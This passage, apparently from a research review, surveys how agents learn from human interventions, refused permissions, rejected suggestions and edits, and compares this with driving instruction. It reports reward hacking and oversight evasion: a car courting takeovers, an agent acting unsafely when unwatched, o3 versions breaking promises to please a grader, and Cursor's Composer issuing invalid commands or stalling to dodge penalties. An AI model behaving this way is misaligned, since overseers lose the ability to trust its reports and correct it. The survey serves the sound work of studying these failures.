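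An overseer can also create a penalty without meaning to. Pronovost and colleagues trained a simulated lander whose episodes ended whenever the overseer pressed an emergency stop, with no penalty attached. The lander still learned to avoid the stop above all else, and it forgot how to land. If a stop counts as the end of the task, the agent loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a next state worth 10, the last action before the stop is credited with 0 future reward instead of 9. Pronovost and colleagues therefore treat the stop as a break in the recording and keep the value of the next state in the update.

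### Relying on rescue

An agent can also learn to depend on interventions. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) let a skilled driving program take over from a learning car whenever the car chose an action the program would be unlikely to take. They warn that, without a limit on takeovers, the learner tends to choose dangerous actions so that the program will drive for it. It then earns a high reward under supervision but fails when it drives alone. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) reports that when its researchers removed the part of their method that discourages takeovers, the car behaved this way and drove straight towards the edge of the road.

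The car could learn this behavior without deceit, though Peng, Li and colleagues describe it as deceiving its guardian. In the first example, at the crossing, rescues made holding speed look good in the same way.

Their remedy is to set a limit C on interventions per episode and maximize

reward − λ × (interventions − C)

where λ rises automatically while the car is over the limit. Suppose a trip with 30 interventions earns 100, a trip with 2 earns 90, and C is 5. With λ at 0, the first trip is better. The second overtakes it once λ exceeds about 0.36, because 100 − 25λ is then less than 90 + 3λ. The limit makes the car less dependent on the guardian, but it doesn't specify how the car should get under the limit. A car that finds places where the guardian is less alert would satisfy it too.

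### What a falling intervention rate can hide

The intervention rate is usually the share of steps at which somebody intervenes, averaged over episodes. Researchers often report a drop in this rate as progress. But the rate depends on both what the agent proposes and what the overseer notices. The invented figures below are for 1,000 planned trips through the crossing.

| | Dangerous proposals | Interventions | Dangerous actions that got through | Trips completed |
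|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 100 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Later: a safer car | 20 | 18 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Later: a less attentive passenger | 100 | 18 | 82 | 1,000 |
| Later: a car that stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The parked car has the lowest intervention rate. The second and third rows have equal rates, but 41 times as many dangerous actions get through in the third. The third row could also describe an alert passenger who misses some kinds of danger, if training had removed only the dangers the passenger could see, as it did with the Road Runner agent and its Blocker.

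Pronovost and colleagues got a result close to the last row in their lander experiments. They compared RLIF with their own method, RIFT, which gives the same −1 for an intervention but also penalizes the agent for departing from an earlier policy that had already learned something about landing. Agents trained with either method learned to avoid interventions that guarded against descending too fast, but the RIFT agent landed while the RLIF agent stayed away from the ground. In a second test, the simulated overseer judged every action, not just the descent, and the researchers delayed its response by a varying number of steps. They then tested the landers with no overseer present.

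| Delay before the stop | RLIF landed successfully | RIFT landed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps | 1% | 99% |

RIFT does well because the earlier policy supplies the goal, which the interventions leave out. When Pronovost and colleagues gave RIFT an earlier policy that had learned only from interventions, it barely improved on that policy's success rate of nearly 50%. All the overseers in these tests were programs.

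People also intervene for reasons other than danger. In the *Q-OIL* study, lack of progress predicted takeovers better than bad actions did, so a falling intervention rate may mean only that the robot stalls less often. When the agent decides whether to request help, the rate also depends on its confidence. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a language-model guard that refers uncertain cases to a person, between 45 and 94 times in 828 examples depending on the model. GPT-4o referred fewer cases than o4-mini, but the paper does not establish whether it judged better or was overconfident.

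*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) adds that the intervention rate is highly sensitive to the threshold at which a monitor intervenes, and recommends reporting the monitor's specification alongside the rate. Gao and colleagues want separate figures for task completion, safety and interventions, and they count a confirmed critical violation as a safety failure even if the robot finished the job. They also point out that withholding help a robot needs lowers the intervention rate while making the robot less safe. The most direct test is to run the policy without its overseer and measure its success, as Pronovost and colleagues did. This is easy in a simulator. On a real road, the overseer would have to keep blocking dangerous actions while someone counted how often the policy proposed them, as Saunders and colleagues did with the Pong agent.

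### Weakening the incentive

Penalising the proposed action, as HIRL does, addresses the agent's reliance on being rescued, but the size and timing of the penalty also matter. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) penalises a simulated car according to how far its proposed action differs from the overseer's, and only at the first step of each intervention. The penalty therefore doesn't grow if the overseer chooses to drive for longer. This approach doesn't help when the overseer is absent, because nobody is there to impose the penalty.

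Unannounced checks address that problem. If the agent in the supervisor gridworld couldn't tell whether anyone was watching, and someone watched in a share p of episodes, the shortcut would earn 47 − 30p on average, which is less than the safe route's 41 once p passes 20%. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, so the agent gains from the shortcut only because it can see when the supervisor is away. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections for this reason, and a training penalty on any statistical link between the agent's actions and the supervisor's presence. They didn't test either idea.

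Random checks remove the expected gain from a dangerous action but don't stop it, which isn't enough when a single such action could kill somebody. They also fail if anything in the agent's input reveals the check. A Blocker that runs at every step, both during and after training, avoids both problems as far as its accuracy allows.

Another option is to stop learning whenever nobody is watching. In *Parenting* (2019), an agent learned from a person's answers to 50 queries in a version of the same gridworld with the supervisor always present, and received no signal for unsupervised actions. After the researchers removed the supervisor, the agent kept to the safe route in 96 of 100 trials and ran into a wall in the other four. It had no chance to learn that the shortcut is advantageous when nobody is there. Its good behaviour still has to carry over to a situation it hasn't trained in, which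 is easy in a tiny grid.

Several recent robot systems keep the task reward and the intervention signal apart. Q-OIL does this with two critics. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) uses the record of who was in control. If an episode includes a takeover, only the robot's actions after the last handover get credit or blame for the result. *TORL-VLA* (2026) trains a separate critic that gives the robot's earlier actions no credit for a success achieved after a takeover. In a latch-locking task, this critic distinguished 165 short stretches of action just before a takeover from ordinary stretches much more clearly than the task critic did.

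Keeping the signals separate prevents the agent from benefiting when a human rescues it and lets engineers see which signal influenced a decision. But it can't show whether an agent that has stopped triggering interventions is safe or is merely in a place where nobody intervenes.

### Language models that side with their grader

The empty-seat problem has a counterpart in language models, where an automatic grader scores most of the training. A model can learn to do what its developers intended or what it believes the grader rewards, and while the two agree, you can't tell from its behaviour which it has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and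 trained the copies further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's described the reverse.

Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
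|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though the strength of the trend varied by evaluation. The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so an evaluation under that belief alone would have shown a clear improvement.

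Højmark and colleagues argue that a model that follows approval is least reliable where oversight is absent or flawed, because the approval is then missing or mistaken. Their experiment changed what the models believed about the grader but did not remove it, so it supports the argument without testing it directly. The models were also trained on a score rather than a person's refusal.

The work of Højmark and colleagues also suggests that unannounced checks will be harder to arrange for language models than for a gridworld agent. They put the beliefs into training documents partly because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its prompt as a test. In one of their hand-picked examples, a model identified the grader's stated preference as a trap and sided with the company's leaders instead.

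## What do refused permissions and interruptions teach language-model agents?

What a language-model agent learns from a refused permission usually lasts only for the rest of the session. Developers could also use refusals to retrain the model, but studies that train an agent on people's denials are hard to find. Published studies mostly use related signals, such as code suggestions that users ignored and drafts they edited.

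*Q&A with William Saunders* suggests having a human reviewer read a chatbot's proposed replies and block the occasional offensive one before it reaches a user. The reviewer doesn't have to write better replies, and Saunders points out that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best one.

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code work in a similar way. They read and edit files and run commands on the user's computer, and in the traditional set-up they ask first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the local copies. If the user refuses permission, the exchange contains these parts:

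- **State:** the conversation so far, including the request, the files the agent has read and the output of earlier commands
- **Proposed action:** the delete command
- **Executed action:** none
- **Next state:** the same conversation with the refusal added, along with any reason the user typed

If the user rewrites the command, that is a correction. Stopping the agent while it works is a disengagement, and it becomes a takeover if the user then does some of the work by hand.

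When an agent must ask permission to run a command, the command doesn't run until the user answers, whereas a self-driving car keeps moving while its passenger decides whether to intervene. A user who takes ten minutes to decide whether the agent can delete a Git branch delays the work by ten minutes, but the branch stays intact in the meantime. This protection is lost once the user lets the agent run commands without asking, because an interruption may then come after the agent has deleted the branch.

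The user can also explain the refusal. A reply such as "Delete only the local ones" contains a reason and a correction, and a language model can act on it immediately, without training.

### Refusal as a barrier

A permission prompt protects the user only if the user reads it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

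The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate experiment that supports the same conclusion. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's task.

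Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, has a second language model check the riskier actions. This checker does the same job as the Blocker in HIRL, but it follows written rules instead of learning from a log of refusals. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. An earlier version did slightly worse, missing 17% of 52 real actions that an employee had denied or somebody had flagged afterwards. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. People's denials helped to test the checker, but the agent learned nothing from them.

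### Refusal as context within a session

When auto mode blocks a command, the agent receives the refusal as the command's result, along with the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. False alarms therefore do little harm, because a wrongly blocked agent can usually find another way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and escalates to the user.

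Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, measured how much it helps to tell an agent why its action was refused. Their program checks each action against formal rules before the action runs. They tested it with five language models on customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. One version told the agent only that the action had not run, while the other also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

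When refusals included the reason, the number of blocked actions fell from 983 to 719, and the number the agents corrected rose from 34 to 48. Average task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%. It improved for four of the models but fell from 75.9% to 71.2% for the largest. Each task ran only once per version, so differences of this size could be due to chance. A program issued the refusals, and a person's reasons may be vaguer or more useful.

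Refusing a deletion doesn't change the model's weights, so an agent in a new session may propose it again unless somebody saves the instruction. Even within the session, the agent can't tell from a bare "no" how much the user has ruled out. The user may object only to one command, or to deleting shared branches by any means. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users say which.

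Several projects learn from users' decisions across sessions, mainly to teach a system when to involve the user. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) has a language model predict a user's next decision from examples of earlier ones, without retraining. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent, then trained models to predict at each step whether the person would intervene. Training improved the predictions by 61% to 63%. People rated web agents 36.8% more useful when the agents used these predictions. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) trains a separate overseer that can let a coding agent continue, redirect it with a suggestion, or pause it to ask the user.

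### Rejected suggestions as training data

The clearest published example of training on people's rejections comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version:

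- 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. That is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. The model therefore learns not to show suggestions with a chance below 25%.

Cursor's method is on-policy, so the company has to release each new version to users and collect fresh data before the next update, a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model mainly learned to withhold suggestions people didn't want.

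In many of these rejections, the user just didn't respond. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, which reproduces the scheme, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes another edit. A programmer who was answering the phone is therefore recorded as refusing the suggestion, whereas the driving experiments treated silence as approval.

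Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison among users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The account doesn't specify whether a denied command lowers the agent's reward.

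Composer also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting these commands as failures. Later, the agent began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. The simulated lander similarly avoided interventions by staying away from the ground.

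Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when the users are real, because real users want their work done. That is plausible for failures that users notice, but less so for hidden ones. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied almost 18,000 coding sessions by open-source developers. When the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, 65% of its output survived, compared with 56% when person and agent shared the writing. But the code written almost entirely by the agent introduced about three times as many security vulnerabilities per line. A reward for code that survives could therefore favour code that nobody checked carefully.

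### Learning from edits

An edit contains both the agent's proposal and the person's replacement. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can learn from edits by copying the edited version, by learning to prefer it to the original, or by treating the amount of editing as a penalty. The first method works like HG-DAgger, and the second resembles PVP, which ranks the human's action above the agent's.

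They tested the first two, and a combination of them, on writing summaries and emails. Another language model played the user and edited the drafts to fit hidden preferences, such as "brief" or "bullet points". A thorough editor applied all the preferences, while a partial editor applied only some each time. The training sets held 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails. The table shows how much a thorough editor then changed the trained model's drafts, relative to their length. Lower numbers are better.

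| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copy the edit | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edit | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Training the model to copy edits helped little when the edits were partial, because a partly corrected draft still has faults and the model copies those too. Training on preferences requires only that the edit be better than the original. Combining the methods worked far better on summaries, but on emails with partial edits it was no better than leaving the model untrained. Real users may also edit less consistently than a language model with a fixed list of preferences.

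Reasons can make edits more useful for training. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to mark the passages they disliked and say why. The model rewrote those passages one at a time, and each rewrite produced a pair of versions. Training on these pairs worked better than training on an ordinary choice between two responses. When a user denies an agent's command and types a reason, the refused command and the one the user later accepts could form a similar pair, with the accepted command as the better option.

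### What a denial or an approval is evidence of

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much an agent could learn about danger from a permission log. Suppose 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, users approve 97% of the safe ones, and they catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did. They would approve about 9,689 commands, 86 of them dangerous, so an approval lowers the chance of danger only from 1% to 0.9%. They would deny about 311 commands, only 14 of them dangerous. A denial is much more informative than an approval, but an agent trained to treat all denied commands as dangerous would mislabel about 95% of them.

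Many denials probably express taste or a change of plan. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, and a plan is only a proposal for how to do the work. Some people in the study by Guo and colleagues discovered a preference, such as for a brand of toothpaste, only when they saw the agent go against it. If HIRL's large fixed penalty, which was meant for catastrophic actions, were applied to these refusals, it would teach an agent to avoid harmless actions, such as buying a different brand of toothpaste.

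Interruptions are similarly mixed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most common reasons in a sample of 500,000, as sorted by Claude itself:

| Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
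| They changed the requirements | 5% |

The list does not include danger. The last three reasons account for 19% of interruptions and don't imply that the agent did anything wrong, yet RLIF would penalize the step before each of these interruptions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents on this kind of case, in which a user interrupts a task with a new request. The agent has to adapt to the new goal even if all its earlier steps were correct.

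Anthropic found that as Claude Code users gain experience, they interrupt more often (about 9% of turns, up from 5%) but also let the agent run without any approvals in more sessions (over 40%, up from about 20%). A training set of denials would therefore over-represent beginners. It would also miss most complaints, which come after the agent has finished. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected to the result after about 46% of turns.

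## How far does the comparison with driving lessons hold?

The comparison holds fairly well for the person who steps in, but less well for the learner. Like an agent's overseer, a driving instructor lets a beginner act and steps in before a mistake does harm, in this case by braking before a crash. But a pupil, unlike the agent, knows what a crash is before the first lesson and can ask why the instructor braked. A pupil also eventually has to drive alone, whereas an agent trained with HIRL keeps its Blocker permanently.

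Several papers make the comparison in passing. Saunders and colleagues point out that human overseers take control of self-driving cars when they expect trouble, as a licensed driver does for a human learner. Spencer and colleagues compare their method to apprenticeship and argue that stepping in comes naturally to experts because people often teach each other this way. *ReIL* (Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita, 2022) compares its method to learning to drive with a coach, who has less to do as the learner improves. One research project based its whole training scheme on the comparison.

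### A driving lesson in a racing game

Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016), in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, start from how a person learns to drive. A future driver spends years as a passenger in a parent's car, then watches an instructor, then drives while the instructor comments. Along the way the pupil picks up the instructor's standards, and so can go on improving alone. Their scheme has five stages:

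1. The agent learns to extract useful features from raw sensor data, without any teaching. This corresponds to the years as a passenger.
2. It copies a human demonstrator.
3. An instructor watches it drive and labels each moment good or bad. A reward network learns to predict these labels.
4. A safety network learns to recognise unsafe situations, in which a safe policy will take over.
5. The agent practises by reinforcement learning without a human. The reward network scores its driving and the safety network stands guard.

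Hilleli and El-Yaniv used Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing game, to test every stage except the first. The agent saw only the screen and could steer left, steer right or do nothing, while a separate controller held the speed at 50 km/h. The road was empty, and the game ran in real time.

The demonstrator drove for about two hours, as fast as possible and ignoring the lane markings. The instructor then spent about an hour teaching the agent to stay in the second lane from the right on a four-lane road, which the demonstrations did not show. The reward network matched the instructor's labels on 97% of the held-out examples. To train the safety network, the instructor alternated between driving properly and driving on or over the edge of the road.

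The agent then trained for about four days with Double DQN, the algorithm Saunders and colleagues used for Space Invaders. Whenever the safety network's score fell below a threshold, the copy of the demonstrator drove until the car was out of danger. The table gives the average number of accidents per 15,000 frames (about 25 minutes of driving), with columns ordered from earlier to later in training.

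| How the agent started | Blocks 0–3 | Blocks 3–12 | Blocks 12–39 | Blocks 39–120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 116.6 | 104.7 | 68.5 | 41 |
| From the copy | 67 | 65.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 |
| From the copy, with the safety module | 47 | 46.1 | 36.1 | 23.3 |

Starting from the copy helped only early on. The safety module cut accidents by about 30% at first and by nearly half later. It had to take over less often as the driving improved. By the end, both agents that started from the copy could complete the track without an accident.

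Even so, the agent with the safety module began with an accident about every 32 seconds, a rate acceptable only in a game. One likely reason is that the substitute driver was a rough imitation of two hours of human driving. In the published version, *Toward Deep Reinforcement Learning without a Simulator* (2018), Hilleli and El-Yaniv suggest that a physical car might instead stop completely and hand over to a human driver. The agent also didn't learn directly from the takeovers, because its reward came only from the lane network and included no penalty for needing one.

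The main claim is that an instructor who cannot do a task well can still teach it by judging the learner's attempts. The agent did learn to keep to a lane, which nobody had demonstrated. But the demonstrator had ignored the lanes as a racing strategy, and nobody tested whether they could have stayed in one. The experiment therefore shows that an instructor need not demonstrate a task to teach it, which is slightly weaker than showing that they need not be able to do it.

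The agent needs a clear signal of the instructor's judgement. When Hilleli and El-Yaniv trained the reward network on only a fifth of the labels, its accuracy fell to 66%, and the agent that learned from it drove worse.

### What driving instructors are supposed to do

Driving instructors have to drive well. In Great Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency sets the requirements for teaching, and its *National standard for driver and rider training* assumes that instructors have already mastered driving. Someone who may have to take over at 50 km/h needs that skill more than someone who only labels moments as good or bad.

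The standard also requires instructors to explain in advance when and how they may step in, whether by speaking or using the controls. *The instructional ability test (part 3)*, the guidance for examiners who assess new instructors, gives an example for a beginner in a car with dual controls. The instructor expects the pupil to control the car, will use the second set of controls only if the pupil isn't dealing with a situation, and promises to talk about it afterwards.

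Instructors usually speak before they brake. As the car nears the zebra crossing, an instructor might ask what the pupil can see ahead, then tell them to slow down, and brake only if that fails. Under the guidance, instructors should take control only in extreme circumstances. They can lose marks for leaving a struggling pupil without help or for taking over when the pupil is coping.

After a dangerous moment, the instructor and pupil should find a safe place to stop, work out what happened and agree on what to do next time. The pupil can then try again, but the instructor first says whether they will talk the pupil through it or keep quiet.

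In the guidance's example of a lesson for someone who has already passed the test, the instructor tells the driver that staying quiet means the instructor is comfortable with the driving. Several of the learning methods assume that an overseer's silence means the same thing, although overseers have usually not agreed to this.

Instructors help less as the pupil improves. Under the standard, they should transfer responsibility for learning as soon as the pupil is ready, and DVSA's *Carry out mock driving tests for your pupils* recommends mock tests once a pupil can drive safely and consistently without prompting. In the real test, according to *Car driving test*, the examiner isn't supervising the candidate and should intervene only for public safety. This is close to testing a policy without its overseer, except that the examiner can still reach the controls.

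This is how instructors ought to behave, but learners do a lot of their practice with parents. *HazAPP*, the protocol for a trial of better parental instruction, reports that parents mostly talk about handling the car and its immediate surroundings, so they are not a very good model for overseers either.

### What the pupil brings to the lesson

Pupils already know before their first driving lesson that hitting a pedestrian is bad. Hilleli and El-Yaniv's first stage was meant to stand in for part of this background knowledge, but they left it out. Even if they had included it, it would have supplied only useful visual features, which is much less than a child learns about roads, injury and other people.

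A pupil's existing beliefs can also interfere with learning. The AA's *Different methodologies for teaching learner drivers*, an article from a British driving school, describes pupils who arrive with ideas about good driving from their parents, friends and films, and interpret the instructor's advice through those ideas. An agent that starts by copying people can have a similar problem. Hilleli and El-Yaniv's agent began with the habits of someone who was racing and had to replace them through practice.

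The biggest difference is probably that pupils hear reasons. DVSA bases its standard on the assumption that people learn a practical skill more easily if they understand why they need it. In its guidance for examiners, it warns that merely telling a pupil they did something wrong is unlikely to cure a recurring fault. Even "you're a bit close to these parked cars" is of little use by itself, because the pupil can't tell how close "a bit" is or whether it matters. A reward of −1 provides even less information, because it doesn't indicate that the problem involves the parked cars.

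A learner who is given a reason can also tell how far the lesson extends. If the instructor explains that the pedestrian might have stepped out, the pupil can apply the lesson to a child beside an ice-cream van. A pupil given only a penalty cannot tell whether the pedestrian or the painted stripes mattered.

There is still little research on adding reasons to interventions. Saunders and colleagues proposed explanations for the Blocker but did not test them, and the evidence from Sankar and colleagues and from CH-Wang and colleagues concerns language models. A robot controller that takes only images and joint angles as input cannot use a reason given in words unless someone converts it into labels.

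Explaining also takes time that an overseer may not have. Hilleli and El-Yaniv used plain good-or-bad labels because the instructor was labelling while the car moved, and grades would have been harder to give. Driving instructors can pull over to explain, and robot researchers can go through the log afterwards, as Zhu and colleagues did when they asked experts how late each intervention had been. In its guidance, DVSA counts feedback given long after an incident as a fault, because the pupil may no longer connect the two, but with an agent, a programmer can attach a late comment to the exact step it concerns.

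People probably also need fewer interventions, although I know of no count of how many times an instructor brakes before a pupil learns to stop at crossings.

The guidance warns that pupils won't always get something right as soon as the instructor has coached them through it. Agents can learn a narrow skill quickly. Parnichkun and colleagues describe an earlier project, *Learning to Drive in a Day*, in which an agent learned to keep its lane in a real driving environment in 30 minutes. Its reward was the distance it travelled before the supervisor stepped in. But keeping a lane is only a small part of driving, and practising it doesn't teach an agent how to handle zebra crossings.

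Pupils also forget what they were taught. According to DVSA, those whose instructor just tells them what to do will probably learn enough to pass the test but quickly forget it. The Pong agent's forgetting was stranger, because a driver who hasn't met a pedestrian for a month doesn't start to think that running one over is acceptable.

Learner drivers and reinforcement learning agents can both come to rely on their supervisors. Driving instructors counter this by handing over responsibility, while *ReIL* gives any action that triggers an intervention a reward lower than the worst total the agent could otherwise collect. It also stops counting rewards at that action, so the agent gets no credit for what the supervisor does next. If the lowest possible reward per step is −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the penalty has to be more than 100.

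### How long to let a beginner struggle

An instructor who brakes at the first wobble deprives the pupil of practice. Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *When Bayesians take over*, modelled how parents handle this dilemma with young children. The parent doesn't know the child's skill and estimates it from successes and failures. After each failure the parent compares taking over with the value of letting the child continue:

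V(continue) = −c + p × S + (1 − p) × V(next)

Here c is the penalty for waiting, p is the parent's estimate of the chance that the next attempt succeeds, S is the value of the child succeeding alone, and V(next) is the value of the parent's position after another failure. With every failure p falls, and the parent takes over once waiting is worth less than stepping in.

Suppose p starts at 1/4 and falls to 1/5, 1/6 and so on with each failure. Each attempt carries a penalty of 0.15, success is worth 1 and taking over is worth 0. After three failures p is 1/7, or about 0.14, which is less than the penalty, so the parent takes over. If success is worth 2 because the parent also values what the child learns, the parent takes over after ten failures.

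The experiment involved 60 parents whose four- and five-year-olds had to put on unfamiliar hockey gear, a task with 11 parts. Half the parents first read a note saying that dressing helps children develop skills such as problem-solving, and the other half read about a different benefit. Parents took over more when they thought their child was less capable and when the part was harder, and less when they had read the note about developing skills. Difficulty made a clear difference only for parents who doubted their child's ability.

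The model reproduced this pattern, but Shachnai and colleagues fitted its two free parameters to the same data. The parents also rated their child's ability after the task, so some may have given a low rating because they had just done most of the dressing. And nobody was in danger, whereas danger is the main reason a driving instructor steps in.

If overseers of agents reason in the same way, when they take over depends on their patience and their hopes for the learner as well as on the quality of its actions. In the example, the same fumbling can lead to a takeover after three failures or after ten. Korkmaz and Bıyık's model of the overseer, MILE, includes the effort of stepping in but not the value of letting the robot learn.

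The parents also behaved differently from the people Wang and colleagues studied, who were quicker to correct a competent robot arm than a poor one. A parent wants the child to manage alone, whereas someone supervising a good robot may just want the job done properly. The data could therefore depend on what overseers think their supervision is for.

### When the supervisor gets out of the car

Human drivers crash most just after supervision ends. *Learning to Drive Safely* describes crash rates as low while learners drive with a supervisor and highest when they get their licence, then falling rapidly for about six months and more slowly after that. Mayhew, Simpson and Pak (2003), in *Changes in collision rates among novice drivers*, also found the steepest fall in the first six months. *HazAPP* gives the total drop in teenagers' crashes as 40% after 18 months of driving.

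Part of the jump can occur even if the pupil drives exactly as before. If a supervisor had been preventing nine out of ten of the crashes the pupil would cause, the crash rate would rise tenfold on the first day the pupil drives alone. New drivers may also drive in harder places, at worse times, and take risks they wouldn't take beside a parent. Overall crash rates can't separate these explanations, which for agents correspond to mistakes the overseer had been hiding, situations missing from training, and behaviour that depends on being watched.

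It is also largely unknown what new drivers learn in their first 6 to 18 months, when crashes fall sharply whatever the age at which people start (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2011). Kinnear, Wallbank and Chowdhury say much the same in *Investigation of young novice driver collision types*. Hazard anticipation is a good candidate, since failing to anticipate or respond to a hazard accounts for over 45% of novices' crashes, according to *HazAPP*. But the new drivers followed in *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* (Day, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) reported changes in thrill-seeking and in how they felt about being a driver, as well as in skill.

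More supervised practice seems to help, though not everywhere. Sweden lowered the age for starting to learn to drive from 17.5 to 16, which greatly increased practice before the test. TRL, a British transport research organisation, reports that new drivers' safety improved substantially as a result. Results from Norway were less encouraging, and TRL could not explain why.

The evidence for formal lessons is weaker still. *Learning to Drive Safely* finds that many evaluations of driver education show no safety benefit, but that substantial evidence supports graduated licensing, which limits new drivers' exposure to risk and relaxes the limits in stages. TRL also found that bans on night driving can greatly reduce night-time accidents, at least while the bans are in force. So restrictions on where and when beginners drive alone have the best record of any part of the human system.

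For agents, this supports removing the overseer gradually, starting in easy conditions, and measuring failures at each step. The figures for human drivers can't be used to predict how much an agent's failures will jump. Those failures also may not fall afterwards, because a frozen policy does not keep learning as new drivers do. An agent that does keep learning will learn from the kind of mistakes the overseer was there to prevent. A company may also install the same policy in thousands of cars, so a hazard the policy has not learned to avoid would affect all of them at once.

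### The supervisor can fail too

A driving instructor is busy correcting beginners' frequent mistakes, giving directions, asking questions and watching both the pupil and the road. The safety driver of an automated car may watch it drive correctly for hours. As the car improves, the safety driver has less to keep them alert, and each remaining intervention matters more.

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The board gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably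 have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The board also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its safety drivers and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Complacency is a problem for training as well as for safety, because a method that treats a lack of intervention as approval could learn from the log of such a drive that heading towards a person was acceptable.

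Driving instruction has some protection against this. A supervising driver in Great Britain must obey the rules of the road as if they were driving, which includes not using a mobile phone. New instructors must also pass a test in which an examiner sits in on a lesson and scores 17 skills from 0 to 3. Five of these skills concern risk, such as staying aware of the surroundings and stepping in at the right time. Anyone who scores 7 or less out of 15 on those five fails, whatever their other scores. Experiments with learning agents measure the agent's mistakes in detail, but few have examined the overseer as closely. Exceptions include the *Q-OIL* study and the repeated viewings in GAINS.
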